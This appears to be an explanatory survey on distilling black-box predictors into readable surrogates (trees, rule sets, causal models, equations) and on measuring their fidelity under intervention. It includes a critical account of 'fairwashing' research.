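# Distilling a black-box predictor into a structural causal model and measuring its fidelity under intervention

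## Surrogates, structural causal models and three kinds of agreement

A black-box predictor is a trained model or simulator that people can run on inputs of their choosing but whose workings they cannot read. A typical example is a neural network that takes in the details of a card payment and returns the probability that it is fraudulent. An analyst who has to act on that probability learns nothing from looking at the network's weights.

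One response is to build a surrogate, a second model that imitates the black box (from here on, "the original") but is simple enough to read. It may be a short decision tree, an equation, or a diagram of causes and effects with a formula at each node. A global surrogate should match the original on all inputs, while a local surrogate only has to match it near one input, such as a single disputed payment.

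Distillation is the usual way to build a surrogate. The builder runs the original model on many inputs and fits the surrogate to its outputs instead of to the true labels. In *DiConStruct*, Moreira, Bono and colleagues (2024) did this with fraud classifiers, training the surrogate to reproduce the classifier's score for each transaction, whether or not the transaction was really fraudulent. A distilled surrogate should copy the original's mistakes too, because a surrogate that corrects them no longer describes the model in use.

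Builders then usually run both models on ordinary data held back from training and count how often they agree. Someone who reads in a decision tree that large payments from a new device score high will conclude that the same payment from an old device would have scored lower. The agreement count doesn't test that conclusion, because the builder never changed the device and compared how the two models responded. According to *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of metrics for explanations, a readable surrogate can perform about as well as the black box without relying on the same reasoning. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) sets a stricter standard than most by requiring the surrogate to reproduce the original on every available observation, but even that doesn't guarantee anything about behaviour nobody has observed yet.

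### Structural causal models and interventions

Stating the problem exactly requires a language for describing changes, and the standard one is the structural causal model (SCM). *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines an SCM as having four parts. The first two are endogenous variables, which the model determines, and exogenous variables, which are background or noise terms that it does not. The third is a set of equations, one for each endogenous variable, that compute each variable from its direct causes and its noise. The fourth is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables. Drawing the noise from this distribution and then working through the equations in order produces one observation.

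Their running example has three endogenous variables: Z (the patient has hypertension), X (the patient takes a certain drug) and Y (the patient survives). A quarter of patients also have a natural resistance to the disease, which is exogenous and which nobody records. In words, the equations are these:

- Z: resistant patients have hypertension 95% of the time, other patients never.
- X: doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and to 10% of the rest.
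- Y: on the drug, resistant patients survive and everyone else dies. Off the drug, 70% of resistant patients survive and 30% of the others.

Among patients who take the drug, 74% survive. Among those who don't, 32% do. The drug looks like a good idea.

An intervention, do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations unchanged. Under do(X = 1), everybody takes the drug regardless of the doctors' habits, and only the resistant quarter survives, so survival is 25%. Under do(X = 0), survival is 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3, or 40%, so the drug lowers survival on average. The records make the drug look beneficial because doctors mostly gave it to the patients it helps, so survival is 74% among patients observed with X = 1, compared with 25% when X is set to 1.

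### Three fidelities in one formula

Fidelity is a score for how closely the surrogate matches the original. The versions of it in this literature mostly differ in what they average over, so one formula can hold all of them:

```
F(D, Π) = 1 − E[ d( original(u, i), surrogate(u, i) ) ]

          with u drawn from D and i drawn from Π
```

Here u is a case (one draw of the background conditions, which determines the inputs when there is no intervention), i is an intervention, and d measures the disagreement between two outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. For class labels, d is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, so F is the share of matching answers. For probabilities, d can be the absolute difference, which makes F one minus the mean absolute error, the score that Moreira and colleagues report. The formula is adapted from *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026), which also gives confidence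 intervals for it.

The three kinds of fidelity are three settings of D and Π.

- **Observational fidelity**: D is the ordinary data distribution and Π puts all its weight on doing nothing. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, treat passive observation in just this way, as the empty intervention.
- **Out-of-distribution fidelity**: still nobody intervenes, but D is some other distribution, such as next year's patients or another hospital's.
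- **Interventional fidelity**: Π puts weight on real interventions, and the tester makes matching ones on both models.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same division according to the user's purpose. It treats every explanation as a surrogate and scores it by its expected error over a declared distribution of causal questions. Those questions need to be about ordinary data if the user wants a description, new input distributions if the user wants predictions beyond that data, and interventions if the user wants control.

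### An example where 95% becomes 50%

Suppose the original takes two yes/no features, X1 and X2, which might be infection and fever. X1 is yes half the time. X1 causes X2, and X2 matches X1 95% of the time. The original outputs X1, but the surrogate outputs X2 because its training happened to pick the wrong feature.

The last three columns of the table show how often each of the four possible inputs occurs when nobody intervenes, when the tester sets X1 by a fair coin flip, and when the tester sets X2 by a fair coin flip.

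| X1, X2 | Original | Surrogate | Ordinary data | X1 set | X2 set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 47.5% | 47.5% | 25% |
| **Agreement** | | | **95%** | **95%** | **50%** |

The models agree on the first and last rows. When the tester sets X1, the equation for X2 still holds, so X2 still follows X1 and agreement stays at 95%. When the tester sets X2, the set value replaces that equation. X1 is unaffected and X2 is now random and independent of X1, so the two match 50% of the time, the same rate as guessing between two possible values.

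So observational agreement does not determine interventional agreement, even when it is perfect. If X2 always copied X1, the surrogate would score 100% on ordinary data, and no amount of such data would distinguish it from the original, but it would still score 50% with X2 set. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this non-identifiability, the statistical term for several incompatible explanations fitting equally well. Adding questions to the test can break the tie, and one question with X2 set to differ from X1 would be enough here. When some explanation answers every question exactly, as in this example, removing questions cannot reduce the number of tied explanations.

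The example also shows that interventional fidelity depends on which variable is set. It is 95% for X1 and 50% for X2, so a tester who sets each of them half the time will report 72.5%, which is not the fidelity for either variable. Asiaee makes a similar point about tests that randomly swap parts of a network's internal state. Swapping each part with probability 0.5 is a much harsher test than swapping each with probability 0.1, and the two tests support different claims.

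Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-Based Simulators*, average the error over interventions, weighted by how much a policymaker cares about each, whereas earlier work by Beckers and colleagues used the largest error. The two measures can differ widely. If X1 is 1 in 80% of cases instead of half, observational agreement is still 95% and agreement with X2 set by a fair coin is still 50%, but agreement under do(X2 = 0) alone falls to 20%. An average suits a user who knows which interventions will come up, but the minimum agreement is a wiser choice for one who doesn't.

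### The causal hierarchy theorem

The example is tiny and rather contrived, but realistic models generally behave no better, or at least we cannot establish from ordinary data that they do.

Bareinboim and colleagues, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sort questions about a system into three layers. Layer 1 is seeing (how likely is Y, given that X is 1?), layer 2 is doing (how likely is Y if someone sets X to 1?), and layer 3 is imagining (would this patient, who took the drug and died, have lived without it?). For a given SCM, a higher layer "collapses" to a lower one if every SCM that matches the given SCM on the lower layer also matches it on the higher layer. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, observational data alone would determine the effect of every intervention.

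By their causal hierarchy theorem, an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution over SCMs has zero probability of any collapse. Collapse between seeing and doing never happens, because for every SCM there is another that produces exactly the same observational data but responds differently to some intervention.

One of their constructions shows how two models can agree on all observational data and still differ under intervention. In the first model, X and Y are independent fair coin flips. The second model has two hidden fair coins, U1 and U2. X is 1 when the coins match, and Y is 1 when U1 is 1. Y is also 1 when X is 1, U1 is 0 and U2 is 1, but this never happens without intervention, because X is 1 only when the coins match. All four combinations of X and Y therefore occur a quarter of the time in both models, and no observational dataset of any size can distinguish them. When an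 intervention sets X to 1, Y is 1 half the time in the first model and three quarters of the time in the second, because the extra condition can now be met.

The theorem assumes that there are finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values, and no causal cycles. The "almost never" is relative to a smooth measure over SCMs. The most important assumption in practice is that every SCM over the same endogenous variables counts as a rival, however odd. Ruling some of these out in advance makes it easier to infer the effects of interventions, and Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that they have not proved a general impossibility. Much of causal inference studies conditions, such as a known causal graph, under which observational data do determine the effect of an intervention.

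Ibeling and Icard proved a version of the theorem that also covers infinitely many variables, and they conclude from it that assumptions strong enough to justify causal conclusions cannot themselves be verified statistically. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) extends the theorem to a simple model standing in for a detailed one, where agreement on a lower layer still does not generally guarantee agreement on a higher one.

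This is a problem for a surrogate distilled on ordinary inputs, because all its training data come from layer 1. But a trained predictor is much easier to study than a disease, because its owner can experiment on it as often as they like and so collect layer 2 data directly. How easily they can do this depends on where they want to intervene.

### Three places to intervene

**Agreement on the inputs** is easy to check. Anyone who can query the original model can give any input to both models and compare their outputs. For a fully specified input, the comparison is exact and needs no causal assumptions.

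Overwriting X1 in a record is not the same as setting X1 in the world. In the example above, setting X1 left agreement at 95% because X2 changed with it. If a tester instead takes finished records and replaces the X1 column with coin flips, X2 stays as it was and agreement drops to 50%. Both tests are legitimate, but setting X1 requires the equation by which X1 produces X2, while overwriting it requires only query access. An intervention upstream of the inputs amounts to a particular new input distribution, which the causal model identifies, and interventional fidelity is out-of-distribution fidelity on that distribution.

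In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) used input interventions to test whether one language model could stand in for another, using eleven models from four families. This is a looser relation than distillation, because none of the models had been trained to imitate the others. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, they measured how strongly each model favoured one answer over the other. They then deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and measured how much that preference changed. Across pairs of models, the median squared correlation (1 would be perfect) was 0.718 for the preferences and 0.451 for the changes. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the figure for the changes was 0.168.

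The gap between 0.718 and 0.451 is partly an artefact. Models that answer most questions correctly will agree on which are yes and which are no, and this alone raises the first figure. The gap mostly disappears when the questions are split by their true answer. The two medians were 0.498 and 0.428 among questions whose true answer was yes, and 0.407 and 0.429 among the others. But 0.451 is still low. Based on repeated runs, the highest agreement that noise would allow is at least 0.913, so most of the shortfall is real disagreement about which sentences matter.

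**Concepts behind the inputs.** A concept is a property that people have a name for, such as the wing colour of a bird in a photograph. No single pixel is the wing colour, so a tester can't change it by overwriting one input. The tester has to either edit the photograph so that only the wing colour and whatever depends on it change, or use a model of how wing colour and the other concepts give rise to photographs. Both methods can fail in ways that comparing outputs won't reveal. For example, if the edit also changes the background, the original model may be responding to the background.

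Moreira and colleagues skip this step and compute the effects of their concepts by intervening only in the surrogate, where each concept is an explicit variable with its own equation. The computed effects are exact for the surrogate, but they hold for the original only if the two models respond alike, which still has to be shown. Applying them to the original also assumes concept completeness, meaning that the chosen concepts carry all the information needed to reproduce the original's output.

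**Inside the network.** A neural network is already an SCM in a rather literal sense. Asiaee writes a small one as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2), where the input X is the only exogenous variable and H1 and H2 are layers of activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes. An intervention changes one of those numbers, for example by setting it to zero or replacing it with the value it had on a different input. This requires access to the activations, which companies selling predictions over the internet do not normally give.

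Interventional fidelity also requires a translation between the two models, because the surrogate's variables are not the network's. A state map turns states of the original into states of the surrogate, for instance by keeping ten units of H2 and ignoring the rest. An intervention map pairs up interventions on the two models. Asiaee's intervention map runs from the surrogate to the original, while that of Dyer and colleagues runs the other way, which matters when comparing their formulas. Interventional fidelity is always relative to a given pair of maps. A poorly chosen pair can give a good surrogate a low score. The opposite error is more worrying. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a flexible enough map can produce high scores for an explanation that the network does not implement.

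Access to a model's internals is also no use if one only observes them. Chlenski and colleagues compared attention patterns, the weights that determine how much each part of a text feeds into the processing of another part. These patterns were very similar across open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.904 for average attention. Yet one model's average attention explained almost none (0.002) of how another model's answers changed when a sentence was removed.

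### The predictor and the world

All of this concerns the causal structure of the predictor, meaning which inputs, concepts or activations affect its output. It is easy to confuse this with the causal structure of the world, or what affects the outcome being predicted.

The drug example shows how much a treatment's effect on a predictor's output can differ from its effect on patients. A good predictor trained on the hospital's records, with treatment as its only input, will output 0.74 for treated patients and 0.32 for untreated ones. Changing its input from untreated to treated therefore causes its output to rise by 0.42, and a surrogate with perfect interventional fidelity on that input will reproduce this effect. But switching the actual patients from untreated to treated lowers their survival from 40% to 25%. The surrogate has no error to fix, because it describes the predictor correctly.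 It would still mislead a reader who took it as advice about the drug.

*Faithful to What?* (2025) reports a related gap in plain regression tasks. Linear surrogates closely tracked a network's output but predicted the real outcome worse than the network did, and in some cases worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Fidelity in that study measured how closely a surrogate matched the network, which did not guarantee that the surrogate had captured what made the network accurate.

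When a surrogate is a causal graph, it is especially easy to confuse claims about the world with claims about the classifier, because one graph can contain both. In the graphs that Moreira and colleagues use, an arrow from one concept to another is a claim about the world, and an arrow from a concept to the score is a claim about the classifier. They allow no arrows out of the score, reasoning that a classifier's output never causes the concepts it was computed from. Querying the classifier can check an arrow into the score if someone can edit the concept, but no number of queries will show whether one concept causes another.

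## Decision trees and rule sets extracted from classifiers

A decision tree takes a case through a series of yes/no questions to a leaf, which gives the prediction. A rule set does much the same with if-then statements. Both make convenient surrogates because they use the same input columns as the original classifier, such as age or number of prior arrests, so a tester can easily make the same change to the inputs of the surrogate and the original. In practice, builders have mostly reported how well the two agree on held-out records, rather than on inputs changed in this way.

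### Trepan: a tree grown from queries

Tree-learning programs normally run short of data. Each question splits the records into smaller groups, so the questions near the bottom of the tree rest on only a few cases. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, pointed out that this needn't happen when the tree imitates a network, since the network can label any number of invented cases. Their algorithm, Trepan, works like this:

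1. Run the network on the training records and replace the true labels with its outputs. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
2. Pick the leaf where another question could help most. Its score is the share of cases that reach it, times the share of those on which tree and network disagree. A leaf with 40% of cases and 10% disagreement scores 0.04, which beats a leaf with 5% of cases and 50% disagreement (0.025).
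3. Gather at least 1,000 cases for that leaf, using the training records that reach it and inventing the rest. To invent a case, draw each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, subject to the conditions on the path to the leaf. Ask the network for its label.
4. Find the single question that best separates the network's classes, and try to improve it by turning it into an "m-of-n" question, such as whether a patient has at least two of three listed symptoms.
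5. Query the network about each new branch. If it is 95% certain that at least 95% of the cases there belong to one class, end the branch. Otherwise go back to step 2, and stop when the tree has 15 questions.

One of the four test problems was a heart-disease dataset with 303 patients, about 273 of them available for training at a time. So even the first split in the tree for that dataset was chosen using more than 700 synthetic patients.

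Because Trepan draws each feature separately, an invented patient can combine one person's age with another's cholesterol. This amounts to overwriting every column at random, so it can separate features that always go together in real records. If X2 in the earlier example were an exact copy of X1, no real record would show which of them the original classifier uses, but about half of Trepan's invented cases would.

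Craven and Shavlik compared the extracted trees with the networks and with trees that C4.5, a standard program, learned directly from the true labels. They measured everything on held-out real records:

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | Trepan accuracy | Trepan fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
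| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The last column is observational fidelity. Craven and Shavlik trained the trees partly on scrambled cases but didn't score them on any, so it's unknown whether the scrambling helped the trees find the features the networks used.

In the promoter row, the tree was right more often than it agreed with the network, which is a little odd. A promoter is a stretch of DNA where the reading of a gene begins, and each sequence is classified as either containing one or not. With only two classes, these figures imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on nearly 6% of the test sequences. Those cases raise the tree's accuracy but lower its fidelity to the network.

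### Queries from a fitted distribution

Drawing each column separately also produces many implausible cases. With medical records that have hundreds of columns, it generates patients with arbitrary mixtures of diagnoses, and a small tree may use some of its splits on patients who don't exist. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, therefore began by fitting a distribution to the inputs.

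The algorithm models the inputs with a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted combination of bell-shaped distributions. Features vary independently within each Gaussian, but the Gaussians have different centers, so the mixture keeps some of the correlation between features. The algorithm then grows the tree greedily. For each leaf, it draws n new cases from the part of the mixture that satisfies the leaf's conditions, labels them with the original classifier, and finds the threshold split that most reduces the mixing of classes. It splits the leaf with the greatest reduction and repeats.

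The conditions on a path restrict each feature to an interval, so an algorithm can sample exactly from that part of the mixture. The older "born-again trees" method drew cases from the whole distribution and discarded those that fell outside the leaf, which left few cases at the deeper leaves.

Bastani and colleagues prove that, as n grows, the extracted tree converges to the tree that the same greedy procedure would build with unlimited queries. This guarantee covers only sampling error, so the limiting tree may still imitate the original model poorly if the model is too complicated for a tree of that size. The tree also stabilizes slowly. With n at 20,000, two extractions from the same diabetes model shared 67% of their questions, compared with 25% for born-again trees. Anyone who wants to treat one question in the tree as a fact about the model should probably extract the tree again first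 to check that the question reappears.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) recounts that Vidal and Schiffer showed in 2020 how to compile a random forest, a collection of trees that vote, into a single tree that gives the same output on every input. The tree therefore agrees with the forest however the inputs are overwritten. But the smallest such tree can be too large to read, and even deciding whether a given tree matches a given forest is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

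On all twelve combinations of task and model, the trees of Bastani and colleagues matched the original model better than trees from CART, another standard program. The margins ranged from trivial to large. On F1, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, their tree scored 0.970 and CART's scored 0.967 for a forest that classifies skin diseases. For a forest trained on prostate cancer data, the scores were 0.900 and 0.818. These scores, too, were measured on held-out ordinary records.

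They also did something rarer and compared answers about interventions. For a user study on a forest that predicts diabetes risk, they had written questions such as whether getting smokers over 41 to quit would lower their predicted risk. They computed the original's own answer as the sign of

```
E[ f(x) | C, do(C′) ] − E[ f(x) | C ]
```

where f is the forest, C is "over 41 and smokes" and C′ is "does not smoke". Since they had no causal model of the patients, do() here can only mean overwriting the smoking column and leaving the others alone. The tree's answers matched the forest's on four questions out of four, and those of a rival rule list on three. On a second task, balancing a pole on a cart, all the answers matched for both kinds of surrogate. It's a good test but a tiny one. The totals mix plain predictions with interventions, and an intervention question needs only the direction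 of the effect to be right.

The tree also showed how a correct description of the forest can be bad medical advice. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it classed those with a nail fungus diagnosis as low risk for diabetes. The pattern held in both the forest and the data, but a physician told the team that nail fungus has no known relation to the disease. The physician guessed that these patients had recently seen a doctor, who had also told them how to reduce their risk.

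Current tools can be simpler than either method. *ReasonX* (2026), a program for querying explanations, builds its global surrogate by fitting a tree to the original classifier's predicted labels on the training records, without generating new cases. These records cannot be used to separate the effects of features that always occur together.

### Rule sets that hide race and gender

When several surrogates fit equally well, their builder can choose the one that looks best. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) tested how far this could go, using records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States to predict who would flee or commit another crime.

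Lakkaraju and Bastani first asked 47 law students which of 37 features a bail model should and shouldn't use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most favored prior jail terms and prior failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a classifier that used race and gender but left out the two favored features. They made this "black box" a readable rule set so they could show it to people and find out whether it deserved trust. It was 83.28% accurate on held-out records.

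The researchers imitated the original model by adapting MUSE, a program that searches for short if-then rules that agree with a given model. They removed every candidate rule that mentioned a forbidden feature and added a bonus for each welcome feature that appeared in the rules. They produced three surrogates by varying these settings. They showed each of 41 students either the original model or one surrogate, and asked whether the student would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

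| Rules shown | Fidelity | Would deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with race and gender | n/a | 9.1% |
| Surrogate with race, gender and the welcome features | 98.9% | 10% |
| Surrogate with none of the four | 97.3% | 70% |
| Surrogate with only the welcome features | 98.2% | 88% |

Hiding race and gender behind the welcome features lowered fidelity by 0.7 percentage points and raised trust from 10% to 88%. The groups had only about ten people each, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal.

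The trick works when the remaining features carry most of the information in the forbidden ones, as a postcode can for race. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that a misleading surrogate exists whenever users would distrust the original if they saw its rules and

```
L(E, B) + 2·ε_R + ε_A ≤ ε₊
```

L(E, B) is the disagreement between the original classifier and its best unrestricted surrogate. ε_R is how far the best classifier that doesn't use the forbidden features departs from the original, and ε_A is the fidelity lost when a readable surrogate of that classifier must also avoid those features. ε₊ is the disagreement the user will tolerate. If the other features suffice to reconstruct the forbidden ones, ε_R and ε_A are close to zero, and the user can be deceived even if they tolerate little disagreement.

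Lakkaraju and Bastani measured all three fidelities on held-out records and did not rerun the models with race changed. The most trusted surrogate's rules don't mention race, so changing race can never alter its output, but the original model's rules do mention it. If changing a defendant's race would flip the original model's label, the surrogate wrongly shows no effect. The 98.2% agreement on ordinary records puts no useful limit on how many such defendants there are.

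Fidelity was high partly because the original model and the models imitating it were all rule sets. A neural network would probably be harder to match.

Researchers call this practice "fairwashing". According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), one proposed check is to measure the surrogate's fidelity separately for each group, because large gaps suggest that somebody has hidden something. But an imperfect surrogate built honestly will also show some gaps, so the check can't rule fairwashing out.

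### Training a surrogate against shifts

A year later the same two researchers, with a third, tried to build surrogates that would hold up when the data change. Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani (2020), in *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations*, gave up the usual objective, which is the lowest average disagreement on the training distribution. They looked instead for the lowest disagreement in the worst case over a family of shifts:

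```
Ê = argmin over E of  max over δ in Δ of  E[ loss( E(x + δ), B(x + δ) ) ]
```

In the loss, B is the original classifier, E is a candidate surrogate, and x is an ordinary record. A shift δ adds the same amounts to every record, for instance two more prior arrests for everyone. The family Δ contains shifts whose total size is at most s₀ and which change no feature by more than δ_max, so only a few features can move far. A surrogate that relies on a feature correlated with the one B uses, instead of on that feature itself, will do badly on some shift that moves only the correlated feature.

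The worst shift is hard to compute, so the ROPE method lets each record have its own worst δ. This gives an upper bound on the objective, because individual worst cases are at least as bad as a shared one. For linear surrogates, training alternates between finding the worst δ and adjusting the surrogate to reduce the resulting error. For rule sets, ROPE samples several shifts and penalises a rule if its prediction differs from the original model's after any of them.

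Lakkaraju and colleagues tested it on three datasets, each split in two: bail records from two states, high-school records from two districts, and patient records from two Californian counties. The original model was a five-layer neural network. They built each surrogate on one part of a dataset and measured its fidelity on both. Two of the rival methods, LIME and SHAP, explain individual predictions with small linear models, and several of these models are combined to make a global surrogate. Each cell gives fidelity on the training data, then on the shifted data.

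| Surrogate | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.79 → 0.64 | 0.68 → 0.57 | 0.81 → 0.69 |
| SHAP | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.67 → 0.59 | 0.83 → 0.68 |
| MUSE | 0.75 → 0.59 | 0.66 → 0.51 | 0.79 → 0.61 |
| ROPE, one linear model | 0.61 → 0.59 | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.70 → 0.68 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.69 |
| ROPE, several linear models | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0.82 → 0.76 |
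| ROPE, several rule sets | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.73 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.78 |

ROPE's surrogates lost far less fidelity than the others. However, the training figures come from the records used to build the surrogates, so part of each drop may be overfitting. Testing on unused records from the same state would have separated overfitting from the effect of the data shift. The figures on shifted data are a fairer comparison, and ROPE with several rule sets scores best in every column.

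With a single model, ROPE was stable mostly because its fidelity was low everywhere. Several local models do better because a simple model can match a complicated one more closely over a smaller region. *Understanding surrogate explanations* (Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues, 2021) describes this trade-off between fidelity and the size of the region. The paper's toy example also shows a drawback of small regions, because a feature's coefficient in the surrogate went from positive to negative as the region around one case narrowed. The feature's effect therefore couldn't be reported without saying where it holds.

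ROPE also guarantees a bound on error under interventions on the inputs. Suppose a surrogate's average worst-case disagreement with the original model over Δ is at most ε. If a single feature changes by an amount that Δ allows, the resulting changes in the two models' outputs differ by at most 2ε on average, because the outputs differ by at most ε on average both before and after the change.

This guarantee, which ordinary fidelity does not offer, is loose at the fidelities ROPE reached. The best surrogate on the health data disagreed with the original on 16% of the surrogate's training records. So ε is at least 0.16, and for labels of 0 or 1, the bound on the difference in effects is at least 0.32.

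### More recent tests, and accuracy on the task

A surrogate's fidelity under a shift can depend on the direction of the shift. *Faithful to What?* describes a network trained on homes in the middle 80% of the income range to predict Californian house prices, and a linear surrogate fitted to that network. It measures fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's output that the surrogate reproduces. R² was about 0.65 on both middle incomes and the top tenth, but 0.289 on the bottom tenth. Because R² depends on how much the network's outputs vary within each group, the low figure may partly reflect a narrow spread of predictions for the bottom tenth.

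Measured against real prices, the surrogate's root-mean-square error was 0.199 larger than the network's on middle incomes but 0.086 smaller on the top tenth. Fidelity was nearly the same in both groups, so it did not reveal that the network was the worse predictor on the top tenth.

The same paper has a starker example, on medical insurance costs, in which the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's output but explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs. The network explained 87%, and a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%. The two linear models have the same form, so the 11-point gap between them comes from fitting one to the network's predictions instead of to the costs. The directly trained model is the better choice for an insurer who wants a readable formula for costs, but it doesn't describe what the network does.

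*ShapShift* (2026) uses a surrogate tree for the narrower task of explaining why a model's average prediction changed between two datasets. On a diabetes dataset, a ten-leaf tree grown in the usual way, to match the model's labels, left 73% of the change unexplained, while a tree of the same size grown to explain the change left 8.1%. On a second dataset the advantage was only moderate. Still, ordinary distillation can use up a small tree's few splits without explaining the particular shift the user cares about.

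*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) looks for simple rules that describe how pretrained networks make predictions from tables of data. Each rule must match the network's outputs and accuracy, and it must keep matching when the researchers neutralise everything in the network except the components the rule names. Trepan and its successors only use queries, so they have no equivalent of this last test.

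### Inputs that never occur

Overwriting and shifting feature values can produce absurd records, such as a defendant with no prior arrests and three prior jail terms. The original classifier's training data contained no such cases, so its output for them may be close to arbitrary, and a surrogate's failure to match that output is arguably not an error.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, make this objection for networks that classify molecules and other graphs. Researchers often test an explanation by deleting the part of the graph it identifies, or by keeping only that part, and checking whether the prediction changes. In one standard dataset, the part that matters has only two chemical bonds, so keeping it alone gives the network an input much smaller than the molecules it was trained on. The prediction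 may then change only because the input is unfamiliar.

The objection rules out a score that weights every conceivable combination equally, since most of that score would come from cases that never arise. Poyiadzi and colleagues score a toy tree on an even grid of points, but they warn against doing so in general. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, which is a milder form of the same fault.

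Many overwritten records are still possible. If a tester changes only the race on a defendant's record, the result will often resemble that of a real defendant. Lakkaraju and colleagues argue that people read explanations partly to learn what happens when a few features change, for instance when they suspect discrimination.

Combinations that are rare in one place can be common in another. Bastani and colleagues found that one healthcare provider had recorded high cholesterol under one diagnosis code for 30% of patients and under a similar code for 2%, while another provider had used the two codes about equally (18% and 19%). A test of a surrogate on only the first provider's patients would include few with the second code.

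Logic or physics ties the remaining features together, and a tester can exclude combinations that break those ties. Zheng and colleagues also keep fidelity scores, but propose new ones designed to be less sensitive to strange inputs.

### Training a readable model instead

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised a more basic objection in a 2019 article, arguing that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. If a readable tree behaves like the network, there seems to be little reason to keep the network, and if it doesn't, it is a poor explanation.

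The usual objection to Rudin's advice to build a readable model from the start is that readable models are less accurate. Bastani and colleagues say this is often true, and it was true of C4.5 in the heart-disease results from the 1990s, where its tree was 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the network. Yet the tree that Trepan extracted from the network was only 2.7 points less accurate, and the gap was no more than 3 points on any of the four tasks. A hospital could have deployed the extracted tree instead of the network, and the tree's faithfulness to the network would no longer have mattered. Distillation won't always help this much, as the insurance example shows. For someone free to choose which model to build, though, Rudin's advice is persuasive unless the accuracy gap is large.

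An auditor doesn't have that choice and has to examine the model the vendor sells, because building a better one would not show how the vendor's model behaves. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) describes how ProPublica journalists analysed COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and how findings of this kind led to calls for regular independent audits. The European Union has since set strict requirements for high-risk AI systems.

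In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), a language model wrote surrogate formulas for clinical risk models that it could only query. On test inputs, the formulas reproduced the models' log-odds (a rescaled form of the predicted probability) with a mean R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for a human analyst's surrogate. But the language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. It's doubtful that anyone could notice a problem by reading a formula that long.

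An auditor with query access also doesn't have to rely on the surrogate for the most important questions. If the surrogate's rules suggest that race has no effect, the auditor can change race in a few thousand records and run the original model on them. An auditor who has only a rule set supplied by the vendor can't run this test, and is in no better position than the law students were.

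## Equations distilled from networks trained on physics

A decision tree suits a table of records, because each question tests one column. For a network that predicts how particles or planets move, the natural surrogate is an equation. Equations are short, and they give an answer for any values of their variables, so they are easy to test on inputs far from the training data. But physicists usually care more about the law of nature than about the network, and they have mostly checked their equations against the law.

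### Symbolic regression

Ordinary regression takes a formula, such as y = ax + b, and finds the values of a and b that best fit the data. Symbolic regression searches for the formula as well. The user supplies input variables and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine, and a program looks for combinations that fit the data.

Most of the studies below used a program called PySR, which searches with a genetic algorithm:

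1. Start several separate populations of formulas.
2. Draw a few formulas from one population and compare them on a mix of accuracy and brevity.
3. Copy the winner and alter the copy, by changing, adding or removing a piece, or by swapping pieces with another good formula.
4. Every so often, simplify the formulas, tune their constants and move some of them between populations.
5. Keep a list of the most accurate formula found at each length.

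The length of a formula is the number of variables, constants and operations in it, so m × r has length 3. (Users can make operations such as sine count for more.) Longer formulas can nearly always fit a little better, so the program needs a rule for when the extra accuracy is worth having. PySR gives each formula on the list a score and picks the highest:

```
score = ln( error of the next shorter formula / error of this formula )
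        ÷ the difference in length
```

*SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) gives one such list for part of a network trained on particles interacting through an inverse-square force. Its last five entries are below, without scale factors and added constants. The scores are calculated from the errors printed in the paper.

| Length | Formula | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Δx / r³ | 0.0687 | 0.10 |
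| 14 | m₂Δx / r³ | 0.0513 | 0.15 |
| 16 | m₂(Δx + Δy) / r³ | 0.0260 | 0.34 |
| 18 | m₂(Δx + 0.59Δy) / r³ | 0.0128 | 0.35 |
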